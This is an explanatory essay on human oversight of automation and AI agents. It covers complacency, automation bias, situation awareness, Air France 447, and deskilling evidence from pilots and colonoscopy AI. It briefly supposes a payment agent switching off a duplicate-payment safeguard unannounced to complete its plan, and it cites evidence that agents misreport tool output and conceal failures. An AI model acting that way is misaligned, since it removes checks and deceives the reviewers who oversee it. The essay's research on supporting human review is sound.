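The rarity of errors affects how people judge the cases they examine. In automation complacency, people check a system less because it has usually been right, so they may not examine a case at all. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance.

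Forty people operated a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, and they had to step in when it missed one. The share of malfunctions that the system detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the variable one.

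When Parasuraman and colleagues removed the steering and fuel tasks, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the system's reliability. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on having other tasks to do. A developer who supervises a coding agent while answering email is closer to the people who were also steering, while an engineer who spends ten minutes solely on reviewing a proposed payment change is closer to those who only monitored. However, the sessions were far too short to show how months of reliable service would affect detection.

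The contrast between constant and variable reliability also matters for agents, because frequent failures on some tasks remind a supervisor to check. An agent whose performance hardly varies provides no such reminder, even if it still makes serious mistakes. Supervisors who switch to a better agent with fewer visible mistakes could therefore start checking less before harm is rare enough to justify doing so.

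### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias is accepting a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Suppose the payment service adds a scanner that marks suspicious changes. An engineer who approves the duplicate payment because the scanner raised no warning makes an error of omission. An engineer who blocks an urgent and correct repair because the scanner wrongly marked it makes an error of commission. Even without a scanner, an approval request contains some implicit advice, since the agent is unlikely to propose an action it judged to be a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues add that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

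In early flight-simulator experiments, professional pilots failed to act on problems the automation had missed, or followed faulty prompts without checking other instruments. The World Economic Forum article gives an error rate of about 55% in scenarios where the pilots had the information they needed to catch the error. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed this research together with work on complacency, which psychologists had usually studied separately. According to Gan and Gan's summary of the review, experts also make both kinds of error, and neither training nor instructions had prevented them.

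Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested the effect in mammography by showing radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The radiologists classified images much less accurately when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right. Very experienced radiologists were misled less than beginners, but their accuracy also fell. This comparison can overstate the harm because correct suggestions may have raised accuracy above the radiologists' usual level. Measuring the harm from wrong suggestions would require the same radiologists to judge comparable images without any suggestion.

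*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a more recent study, illustrates the same difficulty. An AI system read the mammograms first and a second reader followed. The second reader missed a cancer in 45 of 1,760 observations. In 32 of those 45, the AI had missed the cancer too. Automation bias would produce this pattern, because a reader who relied on the AI would have had no warning, but some of these cancers may have been hard for any reader to see. In the other 13 cases, mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries, the AI had marked the cancer correctly and the second reader dismissed its finding. Excessive trust therefore cannot account for all the misses, and a reviewer who learned only to distrust the AI would probably miss more cancers like these 13.

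Some reliance on a scanner is reasonable, and the formula for the threshold shows how much. Suppose 1% of changes to the payment service are harmful, and the scanner marks 90% of these and 5% of the harmless ones. About 15% of the marked changes are harmful, compared with only about one in 940 of the unmarked ones. An engineer with a d′ of 2 who considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm should catch only about a third of the harmful changes that the scanner overlooked. The prevalence effect could therefore cause many errors of omission without any irrational faith in machines. These errors become automation bias when the reviewer defers more than the scanner's accuracy justifies, for instance by approving every unmarked change.

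### When checking less is rational

The same objection applies to complacency. A person with several tasks can't watch all of them continuously, and checking a dependable system takes time from other tasks. It may be sensible to check that system rarely, even though this means missing some failures.

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on its cost, c, the chance that the request is harmful, p, the chance that the reviewer would catch the harm, h, and the loss that catching it would prevent, L. Ignoring false alarms, the check pays for itself when

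p × h × L > c

If an engineer earns $55 an hour, spending 33 seconds reading a request costs about 50 cents. If one request in a thousand is harmful and the engineer would catch 80% of the harmful ones, the check is worthwhile when the harm would cost more than $625. An engineer who skims requests to restart a server may be dividing attention well if they read every change to merchants' payments, but skimming those changes too is a poor risk.

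The number of missed failures can't establish complacency by itself, because people who check the automated system at a rational rate can still miss a failure that falls between two checks. A proper test records how often people look at the system, for example by tracking their eyes, and counts them as complacent if they look less often than the best possible rate, given the likelihood of a failure, the loss it would cause and the demands of their other tasks.

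*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied this approach to earlier data from a flight simulation. The model calculates the losses from each way of dividing attention, and in that task the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than people in the other conditions. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. Parasuraman and colleagues' findings still show that detection can suffer under constant reliability, but poor detection alone does not show that complacency is the cause.

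The rational rate of checking approval requests also depends on whose time and losses are counted. The reviewer spends the 33 seconds, while the company or its customers bear most of the loss from a harmful action. A reviewer with a deadline may therefore check at a rate that makes sense for them but is too low for everyone else. The operator could address this by giving reviewers paid time for the work and not penalising them for justified delays.

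Reviewers may also trust an agent more than their experience warrants. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer who has seen 200 actions has about an 82% chance of having seen no harm. If one in a hundred is harmful, that chance is still about 13%. A reviewer who has seen no harm therefore can't tell from personal experience alone which kind of agent they are reviewing, although the second causes harm ten times as often and calls for more checking.

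### Fewer requests, with more harm among them

The prevalence effect gives operators a reason to reserve fewer actions. Suppose the payment service's engineer has a d′ of 2 and treats a miss as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. If the engineer reviews all 1,000 daily actions and one is harmful, the best strategy catches the harmful action about 31% of the time and wrongly refuses about six harmless ones a day. If the operator instead sends only 20 actions for review and the harmful one is always among them, prevalence rises to 5%. The best strategy then catches the harmful action about 93% of the time, still with about six wrong refusals a day.

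The actual gain would probably be smaller. The radiologists' thresholds hardly changed with prevalence, and in Yan's experiment people who received fewer prompts did not examine them more carefully. The 20 requests might also include many kinds of harm, each still very rare. Any harmful action the operator leaves out of the reserved set will go ahead without review.

Even a perfect selection would reduce the engineer's practice. The engineer would see the same number of harmful actions as before, but only 20 actions a day in total instead of 1,000. The other 980 were harmless, but reading them was one way to learn what a normal change to the payment service looks like.

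## What reviewers miss when they have not followed the work

An engineer who reviews only 20 of the payment service's 1,000 daily actions also loses track of what the service is doing today. Suppose the agent asks to retry 400 failed transfers. This is routine, and the command looks correct. But another team is moving the payment records that afternoon, and until the move finishes, many completed transfers show up as failed. If the engineer approves, several hundred merchants will get paid twice. Even a rested, suspicious and very skilled engineer may be unable to see this from the request.

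### Situation awareness

The engineer lacks situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening in a process and what is likely to happen next. Endsley, a human-factors engineer, divides it into three levels. The first is perceiving the relevant facts, such as the 400 transfers that show as failed, and the request gives the engineer only this level. The second is understanding what the facts mean, in this case that the records are incomplete and most of the money has already gone out. The third is projecting what will follow, in this case that a retry will send the money again.

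An expert knows how transfers usually fail, but not which ones are failing now or why. Knowledge of current failures goes out of date within minutes as the process changes, so even the best engineer has to collect it again. The plant operators Bainbridge describes did this before each shift.

An engineer whose skill has faded over months or years can give the same wrong approval, but a briefing does not fix that. To check whether the engineer lacked context or skill, an operator could explain the records move, allow some time to think, and ask again. If the engineer now refuses the retry, only context was missing. An engineer who still approves it may have forgotten, or never known, how incomplete records lead to duplicate payments.

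Researchers call a supervisor "out of the loop" when they haven't followed a process closely enough to take it over. According to Endsley, such a person has trouble noticing that the system has failed and then working out what state it is in. An approval request gets the reviewer's attention but may do little to help them understand the system's state.

### Experiments with failing automation

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, tested whether people recover more slowly from a machine's failure if it has been deciding for them. Participants worked on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or make decisions. Some made every decision themselves, some shared decisions with the program to varying degrees, and some left every decision to it. Then the program failed, and everyone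 had to decide without help.

After full automation, people took longer to decide and understood the situation less well than those who had kept part of the decision. The participants were students who had just learned the task, so years without practice can't explain their slow recovery. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone choosing a route has to compare the alternatives, but someone watching a program choose can look at the same screen without comparing them.

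*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) summarises a meta-analysis of 18 experiments of this kind that Onnasch led in 2014. DOA stands for degree of automation, which counted as higher if the machine did more of the work at a given stage or took over a later stage, such as deciding as well as analysing. The analysis used a rank correlation, which is +1 if performance always improves with more automation and −1 if it always gets worse. The average correlation was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 after it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. Wickens and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

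The link with situation awareness was weaker, with an average correlation of −0.29. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 experiments that measured it, rose in two and showed no clear change in four.

The harm was greatest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. In experiments that included this change, the correlation for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, although that figure seems to rest on only two experiments. The result fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, because people who choose an action must first work out what is going on. An agent that drafts the retry command and asks for permission has already chosen the action. If it only listed the failed transfers with their history, the engineer would choose what to do about them.

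Taking over a task is harder than refusing a request, so these experiments probably overstate how badly a reviewer who hasn't followed the work will do. But to refuse only the harmful requests, the reviewer needs much the same understanding as a person taking over.

### Whether the effect holds for professionals

Jamieson and Skraaning objected in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that most of this evidence came from students in laboratories. Only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone else, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their speciality. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after the automation failed, and more automation made no significant difference.

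Jamieson and Skraaning then ran their own test, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed nuclear operating crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a power plant's control room. A computerised system helped them through the procedures at four levels of automation, starting with manual work. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. More automation didn't reduce workload or make the crews worse at handling failures.

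Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automated help itself stops or gives wrong advice. In the experiment, a valve in the plant failed to close while the computerised system went on working. Help from a working system might well make crews better at dealing with a broken valve.

They also criticised the measure of awareness. After each scenario, the crews rated how important various plant readings had been. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, which is what they need to know during a failure. Other tests, including one that Endsley developed, measure knowledge of the current state directly. Only eight crews worked under each arrangement, so the experiment could have missed a real effect on failures. The crews themselves also reported more out-of-the-loop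 problems with more automation.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion. When Endsley criticised their measure again in 2024, Skraaning and Jamieson replied that nobody has properly validated any measure of situation awareness for process control, so the same criticism would apply to every study in the field. That is a fair response to the charge that their measure is unvalidated, but it doesn't answer the complaint that they asked about the importance of readings instead of the values of those readings.

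The 2024 exchange also produced some agreement. None of the 15 commentaries defended the usual way of staging failures in these experiments, which is to switch the automation off suddenly and without explanation. Loft, one of the commentators, added that laboratory participants meet failures at random, so they can't learn when to expect them. In the aviation and defence settings he had observed, people learn which conditions make a system unreliable and use that to decide when to step in. An engineer who has supervised the same agent for a year may also know when it is unreliable, unless the operator has since replaced the model.

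The objection about the valve matters most for approval requests. If a payment server breaks and the agent reports it accurately, the engineer is in much the same position as the nuclear crews, and more automation may leave the engineer better informed. If the agent misreads incomplete records and proposes 400 duplicate payments, the agent itself is wrong, and the nuclear experiment did not test that case. So the evidence doesn't show that more automation always reduces awareness, or that experienced professionals will notice when the system informing them is wrong.

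### Air France flight 447

Accidents provide evidence about professionals that simulators can't, but the sample is biased because crews who recover rarely make the news. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

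The plane was cruising at night on autopilot. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals then probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed readings stopped agreeing with each other. The autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode known as alternate law, which lacks the normal automatic protection against a stall. (In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The remedy is to lower the nose.)

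The copilots had seconds to work out what had happened. The plane was still flying normally, and the procedure for unreliable airspeed was essentially to hold a known nose angle and engine power until they could trust the readings again. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither copilot called for it. The one flying pulled the nose up. The plane climbed, lost speed and left its safe range less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it.

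The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection, when the plane was already falling. By then the cues had become more confusing. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed was too low to count as valid, so lowering the nose, the correct response, could bring the warning back. The crew never understood that they were in a stall, and the plane hit the water less than three minutes after the captain's return.

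In Endsley's terms, the copilots perceived that something was wrong with the airspeed but didn't understand what it meant for the flight, so they could not project where pulling up would lead. The BEA wrote that the failed attempt to understand the situation and the breakdown in cooperation led to "total loss of cognitive control". The pilots failed partly because they lacked context. The autopilot had been flying until it handed over to them, the speed readings were unreliable, and no instrument in front of them showed the angle at which the wings met the air. The captain, though the senior pilot, had the least context of the three because he had seen none of the events that led to the stall.

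Weak manual skill may explain the first response. AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) reported that the BEA blamed inappropriate control inputs for destabilising the flight path, and AVweb notes that neither copilot had training in flying the plane by hand at high altitude. An alert crew with perfect instruments might still have handled the plane too roughly. The ignored stall warning fits both explanations, since the information was available in the cockpit but pilots need practice to recognise such a warning and believe it under stress. Flying's *The Final Chapter* described almost all the causes as matters of crew training and expectations. One accident can't show how much each contributed, but it suggests that supplying information during a crisis is not always enough.

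### Developers who supervise coding agents

Few reviewers of agents have to decide as quickly as that crew, but many know as little about what has just happened. Dhanorkar and colleagues (2026) interviewed experienced software developers who supervise coding agents. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the interviews, the developers had become "cognitively distant" from the code they had to review, and found it hard to locate and fix even simple problems. A developer who reviews code without having written it has to work out from the text why each part is there, often while the agent is writing more.

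One shortcut the developers used to save effort was to trust that the agent would do what its plan said. But agents write plans before they meet the obstacles. Suppose the plan for the payment service says "retry failed transfers", and the agent then finds that a safeguard against duplicate payments rejects half of the retries. The agent might report the problem, or it might switch the safeguard off to complete the step. If it does the latter, an engineer who judges the work by the plan won't know that the safeguard is off.

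Another shortcut was to assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual parts. A test can catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for. In this example, tests of the retry command would probably pass, because the command correctly handles the records it gets and the error is in the records themselves.

Experienced developers also relied too much on agents when they worked slightly outside their expertise, for example in an unfamiliar programming language. They probably lacked some of the relevant skill as well as the context, so a better summary of the agent's work would have solved only part of the problem.

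Interviews can show how developers think they work, but not how many harmful changes they miss. Someone who trusts a plan may still look closely at the one step that could delete a database. Researchers could measure the effect of these shortcuts by having an agent depart from an approved plan in a harmful way, then comparing developers who had followed the work with equally skilled developers who had seen only the plan and the final request.

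### What an approval request should contain

Mitchell and colleagues list what an approver has to keep in mind at each decision: the agent's goal, its plan, what it has done so far, the current state of the work, and the possible unintended consequences. They argue that current interfaces aren't designed to help with this. Endsley's three levels are one way to check whether a request covers these items. The table applies the levels to the 400 transfers, using invented figures.

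| Level | What the request should show | In the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | The exact action, what it affects, and anything unusual about the current state | The agent will resend 400 transfers worth $310,000, when a normal afternoon has about 15 failures |
| Understanding | Why the agent proposes the action, what it did beforehand, and who else is changing the same system | The failures began at 2 p.m., when another team started to move the payment records |
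| Projecting | The expected result, the worst plausible result, whether anyone can undo it, and what happens if the reviewer waits | Merchants may get paid twice, and recovering the money could take weeks, while waiting until the move ends at 6 p.m. delays some payments by four hours |

An engineer who reads the right-hand column has a good chance of seeing the problem. But the agent would not have proposed the retry if it had understood the records move, so its request may not mention the move. Mitchell and colleagues also cite evidence that agents can misreport their tools' output, conceal failures, and give reasons that don't reflect what drove their actions. The software that displays the request should therefore fetch the important facts directly from the payment system, the log of the agent's actions and the other teams' calendars. It can show the agent's explanation alongside them,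 labelled as the agent's.

A request can usefully contain only so much information. USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, had 24 aviators work through simulated tasks with automation that sometimes took over. Displays that showed more of the automation's workings increased the aviators' workload, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that such displays helped operators when the automation controlled individual components. The benefit did not reappear when the automation carried out whole procedures, which is closer to what an agent does. A request that puts the unusual facts first and links to the full log is probably better than one that shows everything.

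Information also helps only people who can reason with it. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* that an overseer must be able to test a system's output, rebuild the reasoning behind it without the system's help, and recognise when the task should stop. Finding an explanation plausible is not enough to do any of these. The paper offers an argument, not an experiment, and doesn't establish how much understanding is enough. An operator could check engineers' understanding more directly with a method from situation-awareness research. After an engineer has read a request, the software hides it and asks what will happen to merchants' payments if the action goes ahead. If competent engineers often get this wrong, the request is inadequate, whatever it contains.

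Another option is to leave more of the decision to the reviewer. Slides from a 2021 National Academies event recommend automation that supports diagnosis over automation that makes the decision, but warn that this gives up some of the benefits. For the payment service, the agent could show the engineer the failed transfers and their history, and the engineer would choose whether to retry, wait or investigate. This takes longer than pressing "approve", so it suits a few consequential actions better than routine ones.

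### How long a reviewer needs

No experiment has established how long a reviewer needs to catch up with an agent's work. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment typically spent 33 seconds on the fuller prompts, but that is closer to a minimum, because those requests were self-contained and the volunteers had nothing else to look up. For the 400 transfers, an engineer might spend a minute reading the request, five minutes comparing a few transfers with the bank's own records, and another ten waiting for an answer from the team that is moving the data. Those 16 minutes start only when the engineer sees the request. If the engineer could be in a meeting for an hour, a veto window shorter than about 76 minutes might close before the check is finished. It is safer for such an action to stay blocked unless someone approves it.

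The situation can also change after the reviewer has approved an action. An engineer might check the transfers at noon and correctly approve a retry for 3 p.m., but the move of the records might then begin at 2 p.m. The software should cancel the approval and ask again if the facts behind it have changed, for instance if failed transfers have risen from 15 to 400.

Some decisions can't wait for a reviewer to catch up. If criminals are draining accounts, 16 minutes of checking could be expensive. Operators could follow the example of the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which gives pilots a safe state to hold while they work out what is wrong. The payment agent could have standing permission to pause outgoing transfers for half an hour while the engineer decides whether to freeze the accounts. The pause would delay some merchants' money but is easy to undo. If no safe holding action exists,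 the operator needs somebody who is already following the work when the request arrives.

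## How skill fades without practice

Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person once had because a machine now does the work. For example, an engineer who changed a payment service's settings by hand ten years ago might have seen at once that a new setting would send some transfers twice. Now that AI makes the changes, the same engineer may approve that setting, even after following the service all day and knowing exactly what it is doing. To detect deskilling, someone has to switch the AI off and test the person's unaided skill, meaning how well they do or judge the work alone. Few researchers have done this with AI, so much of the evidence comes from older research on forgetting and from airline pilots.

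### How fast people forget what they have learned

Psychologists have studied skill decay for more than a century, and the early ones often experimented on themselves. Swift learned to type over 50 days, stopped for about two years, and then practised again for 11 days. Like other early experimenters, he found that people can't return to their old level immediately, but relearn a skill faster than they first learned it.

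Arthur and colleagues published the best-known summary of this research in 1998, combining 189 results from 53 articles. Each result compares performance at the end of training with performance after a period without practice, in standard deviations. A loss of one standard deviation takes an average trainee down to about the 16th percentile of the newly trained group. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reports that Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 0.01 standard deviations after less than a day without practice and 1.40 after more than a year. People lost more on mental tasks (1.15) than on physical ones (0.75). This difference is discouraging because reviewing an agent's requests is almost entirely mental work.

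The decline was uneven, however. Tatel reprints a fuller breakdown, with slightly different figures, that shows a loss of about 1.0 after one to seven days, 1.5 in the second week, 0.65 after one to three months and 1.3 after more than a year. Skill doesn't recover without practice between the second week and the second month, so the differences must partly reflect which tasks researchers tested at each interval. About half the results came from gaps of a week or less, and only three came from gaps of more than a year. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which covers only research relevant to workplaces, reports a smaller average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap.

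Tatel's own analysis is much larger, with 457 reports, but covers only skills that involve movement, such as surgery or typing. Accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations for each month without regular practice, and speed by about 0.06. In the journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), people had lost half of their training gains in accuracy after roughly 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after roughly 13 months. These are averages over very different tasks, and the length of time without practice accounted for only about 14% of the variation among the accuracy results. An operator therefore can't use these figures to calculate when a particular engineer will become unreliable.

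The rates apply even less well to experts, because most participants had only just learned the skill. An engineer with fifteen years of experience has practised far beyond the point of competence. Tatel cites a meta-analysis which found that such extra practice moderately improves retention, although Arthur and colleagues found little sign of this in the few studies that reported enough detail. Tatel also found that accuracy declined more slowly on real tasks than on artificial laboratory ones, and more slowly when people had occasional chances to perform. This suggests that the engineer will forget more slowly than a trainee.

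But fast relearning is less helpful to a reviewer than it sounds, because someone who sees one dangerous payment change a year handles each one as a first attempt after a long gap. Tatel points out that researchers often average several attempts after a gap, which hides a poor first attempt. Wobbling for a minute on a bicycle does little harm, but the first chest compressions in a resuscitation may decide whether the patient lives.

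### Airline pilots without their automation

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer found in 1971 that different parts of a pilot's skill fade at different rates. They trained pilots to fly proficiently by instruments, stopped them from flying for four months, and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as remembering procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

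Airline pilots fly often, but automation does much of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, including 623 hours in the previous year. Eleven said they switched off the autopilot at least sometimes to keep their skills sharp. Only two said they also did this with the flight director, a display that tells the pilot which way to steer.

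Casner and colleagues assigned the pilots courses, altitudes and speeds to hold and counted significant errors, such as straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude. The table combines errors of all three kinds. A missed approach is the climb away from a runway after the crew abandons a landing.

| Phase of flight | Autopilot on | By hand, with flight director | By hand, without flight director |
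|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 3% (5 of 144) | 11% (16 of 144) | 9% (13 of 144) |
| Approach | Not tested | 0% (0 of 128) | 5% (6 of 128) |
| Missed approach | Not tested | 5% (3 of 64) | 23% (15 of 64) |

The only significant difference was in holding speed during the missed approach, where pilots without the flight director erred on 38% of assignments and pilots with it on 6%. (These figures come from the paper's table, which Werfelman (2015) reprints in *Use It or Lose It*. The paper's text reverses them.) Casner and colleagues concluded that hand control was mostly intact. They compared the remaining errors to the "rustiness" that Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues observed in their 2010 study of how pilots' manual handling relates to their recent flying.

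The pilots had much more trouble navigating without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and moves through each step of the route. None of them practised this. Of the 16 pilots, 15 could tune a radio beacon and 15 could fly to it, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, seven misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe height. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. The serious mistakes came from failing to check the chart, work out the aircraft's position and decide what had to happen next.

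Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that would normally announce them.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lags | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned height |
| Heading indicator is wrong | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
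| All airspeed readings are wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall |

The airspeed fault resembles the one that began the Air France 447 accident. Unlike the copilot on that flight, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose when the stall warning first went off. But half of them set off the warning at least four times before resolving the problem, and one did so 13 times.

These results don't prove that the pilots had lost skill, because nobody had tested them earlier in their careers. Navigating by beacon and diagnosing faults may just be harder than holding a speed. The link with practice is also uneven, since pilots who sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in training were no better at diagnosing the faults than the others, perhaps because airlines rehearse a few familiar failures. Still, the pattern matches what Mengelkoch and colleagues found when they tested the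 same people before and after a gap in practice, so forgetting is the more likely explanation.

### Two studies of colonoscopy

Colonoscopy offers a more direct test, because doctors now use AI on some patients and not others. A doctor moves a camera through the colon to look for polyps, which are growths on its lining. Some polyps, called adenomas, can become cancer, so hospitals judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. The AI analyzes the video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

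Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined unaided detection before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. Zhou (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the centres assigned examinations to AI or no AI by date, and that the researchers compared the unaided examinations from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, yet their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

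The second study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had AI, while they had it and after it was removed. The table compares the studies. An odds ratio below 1 means unaided detection was lower after exposure to AI, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

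| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Examinations | 1,443, all unaided | 5,013, of which 3,274 were unaided |
| What counted as detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Exposure to AI | Up to three months, with AI still in use for other patients | About 70 to 310 examinations per doctor, after which the AI was gone |
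| Unaided detection, before and after | 28.4%, then 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3%, then 27.2%. Less experienced: 31.9%, then 36.3% |
| Odds ratio | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | Experienced: 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). Less experienced: 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The difference between the two measures of detection could explain part of the disagreement. If doctors in both countries had become worse only at finding tiny adenomas, only the Polish measure would show it. The Polish results are compatible with this, since the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after). But advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could easily have missed a change.

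Another difference is that the Polish doctors did their unaided examinations while still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors did theirs after they had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may therefore be temporary. Alternatively, the Polish doctors may have kept their skill but searched less thoroughly on days without AI because they had grown used to its help. Their search times might have helped settle this, but Zhou notes that the study did not report them.

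Experienced Norwegian doctors may have been at little risk of losing skill because they relied little on the AI. They detected polyps in 26.7% of examinations with it, compared with 28.3% before they had it. Pedersen and colleagues mention that some doctors disliked its sound signal and that false markings could be tiring. People who largely ignore a machine keep doing the work themselves, so this group's results are weak evidence about people who depend on one.

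Differences between patients don't obviously explain the Polish decline. Men made up 38% of patients before AI was introduced and 45% afterwards, which should have raised the detection rate because doctors were more likely to find adenomas in men. Other differences may have lowered it, since the researchers could adjust only for what the centres had recorded. In Norway, less experienced doctors appeared to improve largely because three doctors with lower detection rates performed few examinations in the last phase. The odds ratio of 1.03 accounts for differences between doctors. But patients in the last phase were also older and less often had inflammatory bowel disease, both of which are associated with finding more polyps, and this could have hidden a small loss.

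Chance could also explain the difference between the two studies. Ignoring differences between individual doctors, detection in the experienced Norwegian group fell by 1.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 3. This narrowly excludes the Polish estimate of a 6-point fall, but the Polish interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so a fall of 3 or 4 points would fit both studies. The two estimates differ by about 4.9 points, with a standard error of about 3. If the true effect were the same in both studies, a gap this large would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. Averages can also hide changes in individuals. Of the six experienced Norwegians, three detected more after the AI was gone and three detected less.

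Together, the studies give reason to worry that doctors who routinely use AI can become worse at detection without it. They don't show a lasting loss of skill. Even a temporary fall would matter to an operator who expects people to catch an agent's mistakes during a sudden failure, because those reviewers would have just been working with the agent.

Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating. In a letter about it, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who leaves some of the searching to the AI may use the freed attention to expose more of the colon's lining or to decide what to do about a polyp. They consider this harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or misleading. A human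 veto depends on those same abilities, so the change of term does little to reassure anyone who relies on human review.

In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues compare their result with aviation, citing Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the needles* (2016) as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. Casner and colleagues, however, found pilots' manual skills mostly intact and their mental skills weaker. Searching for polyps combines hand control with visual judgement, so neither aviation study clearly predicts what should happen to that skill.

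### Other studies of people without their AI

There is little other evidence on withdrawing AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the medical research up to August 2026 and identified only the Polish study as direct evidence on deskilling, although Pedersen and colleagues had published their study in June.

Okumura and colleagues studied colonoscopy over three years and found that unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. Doctors who already detected many adenomas kept improving, while those who detected few showed no significant change. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy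 training*, a study of six doctors by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), reports better later performance after training with AI, but these doctors were learning the skill for the first time.

Outside medicine, Zhou cites an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed less brain activity than people who wrote without AI tools. That difference is to be expected if ChatGPT does part of the work, and it doesn't show how well those people would write without ChatGPT six months later.

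### Whether reviewing keeps the skill alive

Pilots' experience suggests that reviewing work every day is not enough practice to keep the skill of doing it. Airline procedures require crews to monitor the flight management computer, for example by checking its calculation of when to start descending and comparing each new course with a chart. The pilots in the simulator were therefore supposed to have spent hundreds of hours a year reviewing navigation, but only one of the 16 could navigate without a significant error.

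However, some of them may not have been reviewing very actively. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots were thinking about something else about 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% of the time when it wasn't. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed fault (correlation 0.76). Casner and colleagues think that pilots who follow the computer's work closely may keep their skills, while those who "set it and forget it" lose them.

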